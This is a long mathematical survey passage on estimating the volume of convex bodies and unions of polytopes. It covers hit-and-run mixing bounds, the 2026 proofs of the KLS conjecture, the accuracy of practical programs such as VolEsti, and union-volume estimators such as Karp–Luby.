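Two papers answered this question in August 2026. *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (Zhang, 2026) proved a mixing-time bound of order n²ψ⁻² log³(M/ε) for isotropic bodies.

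The proof measures distance in a local unit r(x), the largest radius for which at least 63/64 of the ball around x lies inside the body. This unit shrinks as x approaches the boundary. Two points within about 1/√n local units of each other have overlapping next-step distributions. As with the ball walk, the proof must then show that every cut has a large area, but here the area is weighted by r(x).

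To bound this weighted area, Zhang divides the body into needles, line segments that each carry a share of the volume. Each needle has the same proportion of its volume in S as the whole body does. This division comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving mass over the smallest total distance. The surplus of volume in S is moved to the places outside S that have a deficit, and the needles are the straight paths it follows.

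Lovász and Vempala's argument used a single needle and had to allow for the longest possible chord. Averaging over all needles replaces that length with the typical spread of points along a needle, which is much smaller when most of the volume lies on a short part of a long chord. This reduces n³ to n²/ψ². The result also covers densities proportional to exp(−b·x) on the body if they are nearly isotropic. Lovász and Vempala's annealing algorithm uses densities of this form.

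### Kook and Vempala's spectral gap

Kook and Vempala state their result in terms of the Poincaré constant C_P, the smallest number such that every smooth function f on the body has variance at most C_P times the average of its squared slope, |∇f|². C_P is large when some function varies a lot over the body without being steep on much of it, as happens when the body has a bottleneck. For an isotropic body, C_P is at most of order 1/ψ².

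Their proof bounds the spectral gap directly, without using conductance. For the coordinate version, let f be a function with average zero, let ‖f‖² be the average of f² over the body, and let Pᵢf(x) be the average of f over the chord through x parallel to the i-th axis. The spectral gap is the largest λ for which

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖f − Pᵢf‖² ≥ λ‖f‖²

for every such f. If a function is +1 on one side of a bottleneck and −1 on the other, it is constant along almost every chord, so the left side is tiny and the gap must be too. The proof rules out such functions in four steps.

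1. Treat f as a pattern of sources and sinks, and find a flow u that carries the surplus to the deficit without crossing the boundary. In symbols, ∂₁u₁ + … + ∂ₙuₙ = f, and u is zero on the boundary.
2. Set gᵢ = n · ∂ᵢuᵢ. The average of g₁, …, gₙ is f. Along any chord parallel to the i-th axis, gᵢ averages to zero, because uᵢ is zero at both ends.
3. It follows that ‖f‖² is the average over i of the inner products ⟨f, gᵢ⟩. Since gᵢ averages to zero along each chord, subtracting Pᵢf from f does not change these products. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ‖f‖⁴ ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f − Pᵢf‖² · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖².
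4. The last factor is at most n‖∇u‖². If the flow can always satisfy ‖∇u‖² ≤ B‖f‖² for some number B, then λ is at least 1/(nB).

For a convex body that contains a unit ball, B is at most of order n²C_P. The n² appears because the flow must vanish at the boundary, which requires a version of the Poincaré inequality that multiplies the squared slope at each point by its squared distance from the boundary. Shrinking the body by a factor of 1 − 1/(2n) keeps at least half its volume and leaves every remaining point at least 1/(2n) from the boundary. The squared distance at these points is therefore at least 1/(4n²), so the weight changes the constant by a factor of order n².

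So the gap of coordinate hit-and-run is at least of order 1/(n³C_P). Ordinary hit-and-run averages over all directions instead of only the n coordinate directions. The factor (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² then becomes an average that is at most ‖∇u‖² + 2‖f‖², without the n in front, and the gap is at least of order 1/(n²C_P).

The spectral gap λ also bounds how fast the χ²-divergence falls. This divergence is the average squared relative difference between the walk's density and the uniform density, and each step multiplies it by at most e^(−2λ). Reducing it from M to ε therefore takes at most ln(M/ε)/(2λ) steps, which is of order n²C_P log(M/ε) for hit-and-run and n³C_P log(M/ε) for the coordinate version. Kook and Vempala report that GPT 5.6 Pro suggested a preliminary version of the main argument under Kook's guidance, and that they then verified and simplified it.

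The table compares the bounds for isotropic bodies, with R/r = √n in the first row. The last column leaves out constants, sets ψ and C_P to 1, and ignores the difference between the two error measures, so only large differences between its entries are meaningful.

| Result | Steps | n = 100, M = 2, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lovász, 1999 | n³ε⁻² log(2/ε) | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Lovász and Vempala, 2006 | n³ log³(M/ε) | 3 × 10⁷ |
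| Chen and Eldan | n²ψ⁻² (M/ε)¹¹ log⁵(M/ε) | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Zhang | n²ψ⁻² log³(M/ε) | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Kook and Vempala | n²C_P log(M/ε) | 3 × 10⁴ |
| Kook and Vempala, coordinate version | n³C_P log(M/ε) | 3 × 10⁶ |

The step bound for the coordinate version is n times larger, but each step on an H-polytope takes about 1/n of the arithmetic, so both bounds give about the same total computation.

For some bodies, coordinate hit-and-run is much faster than its bound. In a cube with sides parallel to the axes, each step replaces one coordinate with a fresh uniform value, so the point is exactly uniform once the walk has used every axis. In 100 dimensions this takes about 520 steps on average. Ordinary hit-and-run needs about n² = 10,000 steps, again ignoring constants, because a typical step changes each coordinate by only about 1/n of the side length.

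### The KLS conjecture

All the n² bounds depend on ψ or C_P, so they hold in every dimension only if isotropic bodies have no severe bottlenecks. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured this in 1995. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* gives three equivalent forms of the conjecture. Let X be a uniform random point in an isotropic convex body, and let c and C be positive constants independent of the body and its dimension.

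- **Concentration:** if f has average zero and changes by at most the distance between any two points, then P(|f(X)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−ct) for every t > 0.
- **Poincaré inequality:** if f is smooth and has average zero, the average of f² is at most C times the average of |∇f|².
- **Isoperimetry:** a surface that divides the body in two has an area of at least c times the volume of the smaller part.

For f(x) = x₁, the average of f² and the average of |∇f|² are both 1, so C must be at least 1. The conjecture is that no other function is worse than the linear ones by more than a constant factor. In isoperimetric form, the conjecture is that a flat cut is within a constant factor of the worst cut.

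An older bound by Payne and Weinberger is that C_P is at most the body's squared diameter divided by π². The isotropic cube has sides of length 2√3, so in 100 dimensions its squared diameter is 1,200 and this bound is about 122. The true value of C_P for the cube is 12/π² ≈ 1.22 in every dimension. The diameter depends on the most distant corners, while the conjecture uses only the variances, which describe where most of the volume lies.

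The original paper proved that 1/ψ is at most of order √n, which gives n³ steps for the ball walk. In 2013 Eldan introduced stochastic localization, the process of random Gaussian factors that Chen and Eldan later applied to hit-and-run. Combined with other results, it reduced the bound on 1/ψ to n^(1/3)√(log n). Lee and Vempala used a version of this process to reach n^(1/4), which gives n^2.5 steps. Chen's 2021 bound grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

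Klartag and Lehec obtained (log n)⁵ in 2022. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than n^(1/4) only above about 10³⁹ dimensions, so its importance was theoretical. Klartag lowered the bound to √(log n) in 2023, and *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)* (Letwin, 2026) lowered it to (log n)^(1/4). Letwin also proved the Poincaré inequality with C = 2 for quadratic functions x·Mx, where M is a symmetric matrix and the function is shifted to have average zero. No smaller constant works for all log-concave distributions, a class that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex bodies.

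### The proof of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, *A dimension-free bound for the isoperimetric constant of unconditional log-concave measures* proved the conjecture for distributions that are unchanged by flipping the sign of any coordinate, such as the uniform distributions on the cube and the cross-polytope. Song and Zhang next bounded 1/ψ for all isotropic bodies by a constant times 4^(log* n), where log* n is the number of times one must take the natural logarithm to bring n down to 1 or less. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, log* n is only 4. Later that month, Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec removed the remaining dependence on n.

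The proof starts from the result for quadratic functions, which bounds the third moments of X, and extends this bound to cumulants of every order. Cumulants are combinations of moments, and those of a Gaussian are zero beyond the second order. As stochastic localization concentrates the distribution, the random change in each cumulant depends on the cumulant of the next order, so bounds at one order lead to bounds at the next.

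To extend the bounds from cumulants to an arbitrary function f, the proof uses the average of f when the density is multiplied by e^(z·x) and rescaled. Adding a coordinate equal to the sum of f over many independent copies of X, plus a little noise, turns the derivatives of this average into cumulants in a higher dimension, where the same bounds apply. The last step uses a criterion by Song and Zhang, under which C_P is at most a constant times R² if the d-th Taylor coefficient of the average at z = 0 is at most Rᵈ‖f‖ for every d and f.

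Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and mathematical ideas. They suggested the extra coordinate themselves, and they describe their role as mostly understanding the proofs and improving the explanation.

*Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) counts three general proofs from that month, all using cumulants. Song and Zhang wrote one in a revision of their paper. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) gave the third, which also has an explicit constant (C_P ≤ 25), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*. They too worked extensively with AI models.

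Letwin quotes the inequality 1/ψ² ≤ πC_P, which relates the two constants. With C_P ≤ 25, this gives ψ ≥ 0.11, so the area of any cut through an isotropic body is at least 0.11 times the volume of the smaller piece. For the isotropic cube, the worst cut is flat and this ratio is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

### What the proof means for hit-and-run

An isotropic convex body always contains a unit ball, so Kook and Vempala's theorem applies to it. With C_P ≤ 25, the spectral gap is at least a constant divided by n², and hit-and-run mixes in order

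n² log(M/ε)

steps. Their own version, from August, has another factor of log n because it relies on Klartag's bound. The cube shows that the power n² cannot be reduced for isotropic bodies in general.

With ε = 0.01, the logarithm is about 695 for the cold start with M = 10³⁰⁰ and 5.3 for M = 2, so the cold start makes the bound about 130 times larger.

For a body that is not isotropic but contains a unit ball, C_P is at most 25 times the largest variance in any direction. Rounding an elongated body therefore helps hit-and-run, as it helps Gaussian cooling.

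### Walks that use the inequalities

The walks so far need only a membership oracle. For an H-polytope, a walk can also use the distances to the walls to choose the shape of its steps. The Dikin walk does this with the ellipsoid of points y around x that satisfy

Σᵢ (aᵢ·(y − x))² / (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)² ≤ 1.

Each term is at most 1 inside the ellipsoid, so no wall aᵢ·y = bᵢ cuts through it. On the interval from 0 to 1, the ellipsoid around 0.5 extends 0.35 to each side, and the one around 0.1 extends 0.099.

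At each step, the walk picks a random point y in Eₓ, a scaled copy of this ellipsoid around the current point x. It rejects y if x lies outside E_y, the corresponding ellipsoid around y. Otherwise it moves to y with probability min(1, vol(Eₓ)/vol(E_y)). This acceptance rule keeps the uniform distribution unchanged. The ellipsoids stretch with the polytope, so the walk needs no rounding.

Kannan and Narayanan proved in 2009 that the Dikin walk mixes in about mn steps from a warm start. The bound depends on m partly because redundant inequalities shrink the ellipsoid without changing the polytope. In 2020 Laddha, Lee and Vempala weighted the inequalities to correct for this, which reduced the bound to about n² steps for every polytope.

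Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo replaces the straight jump with a curved path. It gives the current point a random velocity, scaled to the local ellipsoid, and follows the equations of motion of a particle for a fixed time. The geometry bends the path away from the walls, which allows longer moves than those of the Dikin walk. Lee and Vempala proved a bound of about mn^(2/3) steps in 2018, and Gatmiry, Kelner and Vempala proved a bound of about m^(1/3)n^(4/3) in 2023. The 2023 bound is below n² when m is less than n².

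For a linear region with 50 inputs and 400 inequalities, and without constants or logarithmic factors, the four bounds are as follows.

| Walk | Steps | n = 50, m = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Dikin walk | mn | 20,000 |
| Weighted Dikin walk | n² | 2,500 |
| Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 2018 | mn^(2/3) | 5,400 |
| Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 2023 | m^(1/3)n^(4/3) | 1,400 |

Each of these steps requires computing a Dikin ellipsoid, which takes about mn² operations with standard linear algebra. In this example that is a million operations, compared with 20,000 for a hit-and-run step. In isotropic position, hit-and-run also has a bound of order n² steps, so the weighted Dikin walk has no advantage there. It is more useful for a long, thin region, where hit-and-run would need either many more steps or a separate rounding stage.

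## What randomized volume programs achieve in practice

In 100 dimensions, running the number of random-walk steps used in the proofs would take too long to be practical. Actual programs run far shorter walks and stop when the estimate seems to have settled. Their estimates are often within a few percent of the true volume on standard test bodies, but they don't have the (ε, δ)-guarantee.

### The cost of the proven walk lengths

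Cousins and Vempala (2015), in *A practical volume algorithm*, quote a bound for hit-and-run that includes its constant. From an M-warm start, the walk is within distance ε of the uniform distribution after

10¹⁰ · n²(R/r)² · ln(M/ε)

steps, where r and R are again the radii of the inner and outer balls. For the cube [−1, 1]¹⁰⁰, r is 1 and R is 10. With M = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 3 × 10¹⁶ steps. At a million steps per second, one random point would take about 950 years.

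Even without the factor of 10¹⁰, the bound gives 3 million steps, or three seconds, per point. Gaussian cooling needs about 3 million independent points for a 10% error in this dimension, so the computation would take 104 days. A constant of 100 would raise that to 28 years. The n² bounds of 2026 would reduce the 104 days to about one day if their constants were 1.

The proven version of Gaussian cooling has an even larger constant. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm that Cousins and Vempala analysed takes at least 10²² steps per point. Their practical program estimates the volume of the 100-dimensional cube in about 2 million steps in total.

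### Shorter walks and cheaper steps

Ge, Ma and Zhang introduced PolyVest in *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (2014). It combines the chain of nested balls with coordinate hit-and-run. Emiris and Fisikopoulos use the same combination in VolEsti, described in *Practical Polytope Volume Approximation* (2018). In n dimensions, VolEsti records a point every 10 + n/10 steps, which is 20 steps when n = 100. Shaw, Sarkar and Meel's program ttc, described in *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (2025), takes n steps per point. Their paper cites 10¹⁰ · n² as the proven number of steps per point.

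Coordinate moves take little computation because the program can store the slack bᵢ − aᵢ·x of every inequality and update it without multiplying by the whole matrix. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (0.2, 0.3) has slacks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Raising x₁ by 0.1 changes them to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. On a randomly rotated 100-dimensional cube, VolEsti took 40 minutes with coordinate moves and almost six and a half hours with random directions.

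Both programs also reuse points by working from the largest body inwards. If a uniform random point in one body also lies in the next smaller body, it is uniform there too. At least half of the points can be reused this way, so each later stage needs to generate at most half of its points. Ge and colleagues report that reuse cut the running time by more than 70% on many polytopes.

### Convergence tests in place of proofs

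Cousins and Vempala's practical program uses a sequence of Gaussians, as in the theoretical algorithm, but chooses the sequence while running. At each stage it takes a small sample and flattens the Gaussian as far as it can while keeping the estimated relative variance of the next ratio below 1. It then averages over every point the walk visits, although consecutive points are strongly correlated.

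To decide when a ratio is accurate enough, the program keeps the last 4n² + 500 values of its running average, where n is the dimension (40,500 values for n = 100). For m ratios and a requested relative error ε, it stops when the largest and smallest of these values differ by at most ε/(2√m) times the largest.

This test can stop too early, and Cousins and Vempala have no good bound on how often that happens. After k steps, a new value moves the average by only 1/k of the difference between that value and the average. After many steps, the average therefore changes slowly even if the walk has explored only part of the body.

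Chalkis, Emiris and Fisikopoulos (2019), in *Practical volume estimation by a new annealing schedule for cooling convex bodies*, use statistical tests to choose each nested ball so that the next body fills a set share of the current one, for example between 25% and 30%. This reduces the number of balls needed, and the program does not have to find balls inside and around the polytope first.

### Accuracy on known volumes

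The table shows results for bodies whose volumes are known. The spread is the standard deviation of the results from repeated runs, divided by their mean. PolyVest uses a fixed number of sample points instead of a requested error.

| Program | Body | Dimension | Requested error | Time per run | Error of the mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyVest | Cube | 40 | – | 73 s | 0.6% low | 4% |
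| Cousins–Vempala | Cube | 100 | 20% | 468 s | 3% low | 17% |
| Cousins–Vempala | Regular simplex | 100 | 20% | 830 s | 20% low | 48% |
| Cousins–Vempala | Corner simplex | 50 | 20% | 821 s | 14% low | 69% |
| Cousins–Vempala | Birkhoff polytope, order 10 | 81 | 20% | 539 s | 8% low | 26% |
| VolEsti | Cube | 100 | 100% | 1,285 s | 0.8% high | 4% |
| VolEsti | Corner simplex | 100 | 100% | 908 s | 0.3% | 4% |
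| VolEsti | Birkhoff polytope, order 10 | 81 | 100% | 1,035 s | 1.5% high | 6% |

The requested error poorly predicts the observed error. A requested error of 100% allows any answer between zero and twice the true volume, but VolEsti's estimates were typically within a few percent of the true volume. VolEsti takes about 100 times as many steps as Cousins and Vempala's program, but each step takes less computation.

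Simplices are difficult for hit-and-run because much of their volume lies near sharp corners, which the walk enters rarely and leaves slowly. For the 50-dimensional corner simplex, only 70 of 200 runs of Cousins and Vempala's program came within the requested 20% of the true volume. Averaging ten runs raised the success rate from 35% to 65%, but the mean of all 200 runs was still 14% low, a bias that averaging cannot remove.

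The program's mean was too low on every body in this set of tests. Unlike random errors, which partly cancel, a shared bias remains when a user adds up many volumes for a union of polytopes.

### Long thin bodies

Emiris and Fisikopoulos tested the effect of rounding on a box 100 times as long as it is wide, whose long side was not parallel to any axis. In 20 dimensions, the average estimate without rounding was 60% too low, and even the highest estimate was 31% too low. With rounding, the average was within 1% of the true volume, and the running time rose only from 5.6 to 6.7 seconds.

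A very long body can require several rounds of rounding. Cousins and Vempala describe a box with one side of length 10⁹ and all others of length 1. The first walk covers so little of the long side that the box may look only 20 times as long as it is wide. Shrinking the long side by a factor of 20 leaves a length of 5 × 10⁷, and the program then repeats the process. At this rate, seven rounds are enough.

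For some bodies, rounding takes most of the computation. On a randomly stretched 50-dimensional cube, Cousins and Vempala's program used 6.2 million steps for rounding and 0.5 million for the volume. They report that rounding becomes prohibitively slow much above 50 dimensions, which makes skipping it very tempting.

A fixed walk length that ignores shape also fails on thin bodies. In *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*, Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026) ran ttc with walks of 1000n steps on unions of boxes. The error tended to grow as the boxes became thinner, and it exceeded the 20% target on some of the unions.

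### Checking an unknown volume

Close agreement between repeated runs of a program, which users often check, can be misleading. In one of Emiris and Fisikopoulos's tests on the Birkhoff polytope of order 10, all the estimates lay within about 1% of each other, but their mean was 15% below the true volume. This test used the longest of three walk lengths, and the two shorter ones gave smaller errors.

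Ge and colleagues cut a polytope in two with a random hyperplane and estimated the volumes of the whole and both parts. In 40 dimensions, the average estimates for the two parts added up to within 0.23% of the average estimate for the whole. This check can reveal errors that depend on a body's shape, but a program that always returned 80% of the true volume would also pass it.

The exact volume of the 196-dimensional Birkhoff polytope of order 15 is unknown. Cousins and Vempala's program gave an average estimate of 4.97 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵ in about 1.6 hours per run, and longer runs suggested 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵. VolEsti gave 5.70 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵ in just under nine hours.

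Emiris and Fisikopoulos compared their estimates with a formula by Canfield and McKay that becomes exact as the order grows. For order 15, the formula gives 5.94 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵. The ratio of their estimates to the formula's values approaches 1, which they took as evidence of the estimates' quality.

Extrapolating from the known volumes gives a more precise test. The ratio of the true volume to the formula's value rises smoothly from 0.853 at order 6 to 0.896 at order 10. If this trend continues, the ratio is about 0.92 at order 15, which gives a volume of about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵. Compared with that volume, VolEsti's estimate is about 4% too high, the average of Cousins and Vempala's shorter runs is about 9% too low, and their longer runs are close.

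### Polytopes given by vertices

For a V-polytope, finding where a line leaves the body requires solving a linear program, so each step of the walk is slow. Chalkis and colleagues compensate by using very few nested balls. Their program used two balls and took 406 seconds for the 100-dimensional cross-polytope, which has 200 vertices but 2¹⁰⁰ facets.

Randomized volume programs also handle zonotopes, which are sums of line segments. For a random zonotope with 200 segments in 100 dimensions, one program took less than 10 hours. The usual exact formula adds one determinant for every choice of 100 of the 200 segments, or about 9 × 10⁵⁸ in total.

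The volesti package, a successor to VolEsti, includes several random walks. *Volesti* (2020) describes coordinate hit-and-run as the main choice for H-polytopes. For V-polytopes and zonotopes, the package also offers the billiard walk, in which a point moves in a straight line and bounces off the facets. A tutorial for FOSDEM (2025), a conference on open-source software, covers the package's functions for volume, rounding and integration.

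*On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* is a recent paper that uses volumes to compare how tightly the metric polytope, the rooted metric polytope and the elliptope enclose the cut polytope of a graph with n vertices. Exact volumes of the metric polytope were available only up to n = 7 (21 dimensions). Avis, Devroye and Deza used volesti to estimate them up to n = 25 (300 dimensions and 9,200 inequalities).

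The metric polytope provably becomes larger than the elliptope, a curved body, as n grows, although the elliptope is 34 times as large at n = 7. Volume estimates place the crossover near n = 13. A 20% error in these estimates matters little when determining which body is larger, except close to the crossover.

### Metabolic networks and very high dimensions

A metabolic network model has one variable for the rate of each chemical reaction in a cell. In a steady state, the cell produces each substance as fast as it consumes it, which gives a system of linear equations. Together with limits on the rates, these equations define a polytope that is usually very elongated. Biologists sample from it to learn which combinations of rates are possible.

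Hit-and-run programs first use the equations to eliminate variables. This tends to turn a matrix of mostly zeros into one with few zeros, so each step takes more arithmetic. *Sampling with Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a Constrained Space* (2022) keeps the equations, which preserves the zeros, and moves along curved paths that adapt to the distances to the polytope's walls. It reports efficient sampling in more than 100,000 dimensions and a 1,000-fold speed-up on RECON3D, then the largest published human metabolic network.

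*Condition-number-independent convergence rate of Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with numerical integrators* (2022) cites this sampler's use for volume computation in up to half a million dimensions. It also proves a convergence rate that does not depend on how elongated the polytope is, for a version that follows the curved paths numerically, as a program must. But a program that stops its walk earlier than the proof requires has the same problem as one that uses hit-and-run.

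### What a user can claim

The shortcuts differ in how much of the theory they preserve.

| Shortcut | What still holds | What no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding from a rough sample | Dividing by the determinant is exact for any invertible change of coordinates | The body may still be elongated, so the walk may need more steps |
| Adaptive sequence of bodies or Gaussians | The product of the true ratios is the volume for any sequence | A small sample may underestimate the variance of a ratio |
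| Coordinate moves | The uniform distribution stays unchanged | The proven step bound is about n times larger |
| Reused points | A uniform point of the larger body that lies in the smaller one is uniform there | Errors in different ratios are no longer independent |
| Short fixed walk | The distribution approaches the uniform one as the walk gets longer | No bound applies at the length used |
| Stopping when the average settles | The average converges if the walk continues | The chance of stopping too early is unknown |

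Given the last two rows, a user cannot claim with 99% confidence that an estimate is within 10% of the true volume. The user can instead report the mean and spread of repeated runs, the walk length, whether the program rounded the body, and how much the mean changed when the walk length doubled. It is also useful to report the error that the same settings produce on a body of known volume, if that body has a similar dimension and similarly sharp corners.

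In low dimensions, sampling independent points from a box around the polytope still gives a volume estimate with a rigorous guarantee. The volume of the largest ball inside an H-polytope is always a lower bound on the polytope's volume, but in high dimensions this bound is usually far too small to be useful.

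## The volume of a union of boxes or polytopes

Adding the volumes of overlapping polytopes counts the shared parts more than once. Shaw and colleagues illustrate this with two squares, [10, 30]² and [20, 40]². Each has an area of 400 and they share an area of 100, so their areas sum to 800 but their union has an area of 700.

Inclusion–exclusion gives the exact volume of a union by correcting the sum of the individual volumes for overlaps. For three sets, it adds the three volumes, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and adds back the part that all three share. For m sets, the formula has 2ᵐ − 1 terms, which is more than a trillion for m = 40. Each term is the volume of an intersection, which can be #P-hard to compute for polytopes.

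Approximating the terms does not help much, because large terms cancel, as they do in Lawrence's formula. For 40 copies of one set with volume 1, the volumes of the overlaps of 20 sets at a time add up to 138 billion, so a 1% error in that sum is more than a billion times the true volume. Stopping the sum early gives alternating upper and lower bounds, but here the first two bounds are 40 and −740.

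### Klee's measure problem

In 1977 Victor Klee asked how fast an algorithm can compute the total length covered by m intervals. Sorting the endpoints and sweeping along the line takes about m log m steps, and Fredman and Weide proved in 1978 that this is optimal. The same question for boxes with sides parallel to the axes became known as Klee's measure problem.

In the plane, Jon Bentley's method moves a vertical line across the rectangles and tracks how much of it they cover. For the two squares, the covered length is 20 up to x = 20, then 30 up to x = 30, then 20 again, which gives an area of 200 + 300 + 200 = 700. With a suitable data structure, the method also takes about m log m steps.

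In n dimensions, sweeping takes about m^(n−1) steps. Overmars and Yap reduced this to m^(n/2) log m in 1988. *Klee's Measure Problem Made Easy* (Chan, 2013) gave a much simpler algorithm that removes the logarithm for n ≥ 3. It computes the uncovered volume inside a large box, or cell, by repeating two steps.

1. **Simplify.** Some boxes cross the whole cell in every direction but one, so they form slabs. Delete the slabs and push the rest of the cell together, which leaves the uncovered volume unchanged.
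2. **Cut.** Divide the cell in two at right angles to one axis, and treat each half in the same way with the next axis.

After the first step, every remaining box has part of an (n − 2)-dimensional face (an edge, in three dimensions) inside the cell. Chan gives these faces weights and places the cut so that their total weight in each half is smaller by a factor of 2^(2/n). If the total starts at N, which is proportional to m for a fixed dimension, then after about (n/2) log₂ N rounds there are N^(n/2) cells, each with only a few faces left.

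Ignoring constant factors, Chan's algorithm takes about 32,000 steps for a thousand boxes in three dimensions, 32 million in five and 10³⁰ in twenty. If all the boxes are cubes, the exponent falls to about (n + 1)/3 in n dimensions, which still gives 10²¹ steps in twenty dimensions.

Some evidence suggests that the m^(n/2) running time is hard to improve. Chan points out that a fast algorithm for Klee's problem could decide whether a graph with √m vertices contains n vertices that are all joined to one another. Trying every group of n vertices takes about m^(n/2) steps, and the best methods that avoid fast matrix multiplication are hardly faster. Gorbachev and Künnemann later derived lower bounds for four or more dimensions from an assumption about the same search in hypergraphs, but *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes that assumption.

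In *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects*, Bringmann and Friedrich (2008) proved that computing the exact volume is #P-hard when the dimension is part of the input. They start from a logical formula such as (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), and turn each clause into a box with one corner at the origin. The box has side length 1 along the variables in the clause and 2 along the others. Each true/false assignment corresponds to a unit cube, and the boxes cover exactly the cubes of the assignments that make the formula false.

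In this example, the boxes measure 1 × 1 × 2 and 2 × 1 × 1 and overlap in a unit cube, so their union has volume 3. The formula therefore has 8 − 3 = 5 solutions. Counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-hard in general, so the volume of a union can be hard to compute even when each piece's volume is a simple product.

### The Karp–Luby estimator

In 1983 Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a way to estimate the size of a union by drawing random points from the sets themselves. For sets whose volumes add up to S, one version works as follows.

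1. Choose a set at random, with probability proportional to its volume.
2. Draw a uniform random point x from that set.
3. Count the sets that contain x, and record 1/k(x), where k(x) is the count.
4. Repeat, and multiply the average of the recorded numbers by S.

A point in k(x) sets has k(x) ways of being drawn, so its probability density is k(x)/S. The recorded number cancels this preference for overlaps. If the union U has volume V,

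E[1/k(x)] = ∫ (1/k(x)) · (k(x)/S) dx = V/S,

where the integral runs over U.

For the two squares, S is 800. A quarter of the points fall in the overlap and have the value 1/2, and the others have the value 1. The average is 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, so the area of the union is 800 · 7/8 = 700.

The number of samples depends on the relative variance of 1/k(x). Since 1/k(x) is at most 1, its square is at most 1/k(x), so the relative variance is at most S/V. Each point lies in at most m sets, so S is at most mV and the relative variance is at most m. By Chebyshev's inequality, 4m/ε² samples give a relative error of at most ε with probability at least 3/4.

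This bound does not depend on the volume of the surrounding region. Suppose the two squares lie in a region with area 10¹². By the same inequality, sampling uniformly from the region would take about 570 billion points for a 10% error. The Karp–Luby estimator needs at most 800 points, or 25 if we use the actual variance for these squares.

Counting the sets that contain x takes m membership tests, so the total is about 4m²/ε². In 1989 Karp, Luby and Neal Madras removed a factor of m from this total. Their algorithm tests randomly chosen sets until it finds one that contains x. This takes m/k(x) tests on average, so the average number of tests, multiplied by S/m, again estimates V. For the two squares, a point in the overlap takes one test, and a point elsewhere takes two on average. The overall average is 7/4, which gives V = 400 · 7/4 = 700.

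In the version that Bringmann and Friedrich analyse, about 17(1 + ε)m/ε² tests are enough for a success probability of 3/4. With a 10% error, this is about 73,000 tests for 40 sets and 1.8 million for a thousand boxes in twenty dimensions. The exact algorithm would take 10³⁰ steps for those thousand boxes.

### Why the factor m remains

Bringmann, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation*, proved that the number of queries must grow as m/ε² if an algorithm can only query a set's volume, sample a random point from it, or test whether it contains a given point. For decades nobody had known whether growth as m + 1/ε² might be enough.

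Their proof encodes two lists of ℓ signs in two sets of small rectangles. The union gains one rectangle for every position where the lists differ, so a close estimate of its volume is enough to decide whether the lists mostly agree. Deciding this requires reading on the order of ℓ signs, and they choose ℓ = 1/(16ε²). To make each sign harder to find, they cut every rectangle into m slivers and distribute the slivers randomly among m sets. They also give all the sets a large common area, so most random points provide no information about the signs.

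An algorithm that can read the corner coordinates of boxes can do better. Bringmann, Larsen and colleagues give one that takes about (m + 1/ε²) · (log m)^(2n+1) steps in fixed dimension n, but the logarithms limit its practical value. For a million boxes in three dimensions, the logarithmic factor is about 1.2 billion, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms. Replacing m/ε² with m + 1/ε² reduces the bound by at most a factor of a million, so m/ε² is still the smaller bound for this many boxes, whatever the value of ε.

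### Polytopes with estimated volumes

For general polytopes, a program has only estimates of the individual volumes and nearly uniform points from a random walk. Bringmann and Friedrich proved that the union estimator still works if the relative error of each volume is at most ε²/(47m) and the density of the random points is close to uniform everywhere in the body. Combined with volume and sampling algorithms for convex bodies, this result gives an FPRAS for the volume of their union.

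With 40 polytopes and ε = 0.1, these tolerances require each volume to be accurate to about five parts in a million. Since the running time of the volume algorithms grows as the inverse square of the allowed error, each estimate would take about 350 million times as long as one with a 10% error.

### Keeping a thinned sample

In 2021 Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty introduced an estimator that reads the sets one at a time and stores only a small sample of the union. Bhore, Bringmann and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic and Streaming Algorithms for Union Volume Estimation*, describe it in a simple form. The sample has density p, meaning an average of p points per unit of volume.

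1. When a new set arrives, delete every stored point that lies in it.
2. Add fresh random points from the new set with density p.
3. If the sample is too large, delete each point with probability 1/2 and halve p.
4. At the end, divide the number of stored points by p.

The deletions prevent double counting, because only the last set that contains a location can leave points there. On average, with p = 1/10, the first square adds 40 points. Processing the second square then removes the 10 in the overlap and adds 40 more, which leaves 70 points and gives an estimate of 70/p = 700.

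The sample needs only about log(m)/ε² points, no matter how many sets arrive. *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model* (2026) states Klee's problem in this form for boxes of integer points, and lists databases and counting triangles in graphs as applications.

Removing a set is harder than adding one, because the points deleted when the set was added may belong in the sample again. Bhore and colleagues handle this by storing references to all the sets and counting how many sets contain each sample point. Their algorithm supports additions and removals in time that grows as a power of log m, which could help a program that repeatedly replaces a coarse piece with finer ones.

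### ttc and overlapping covers

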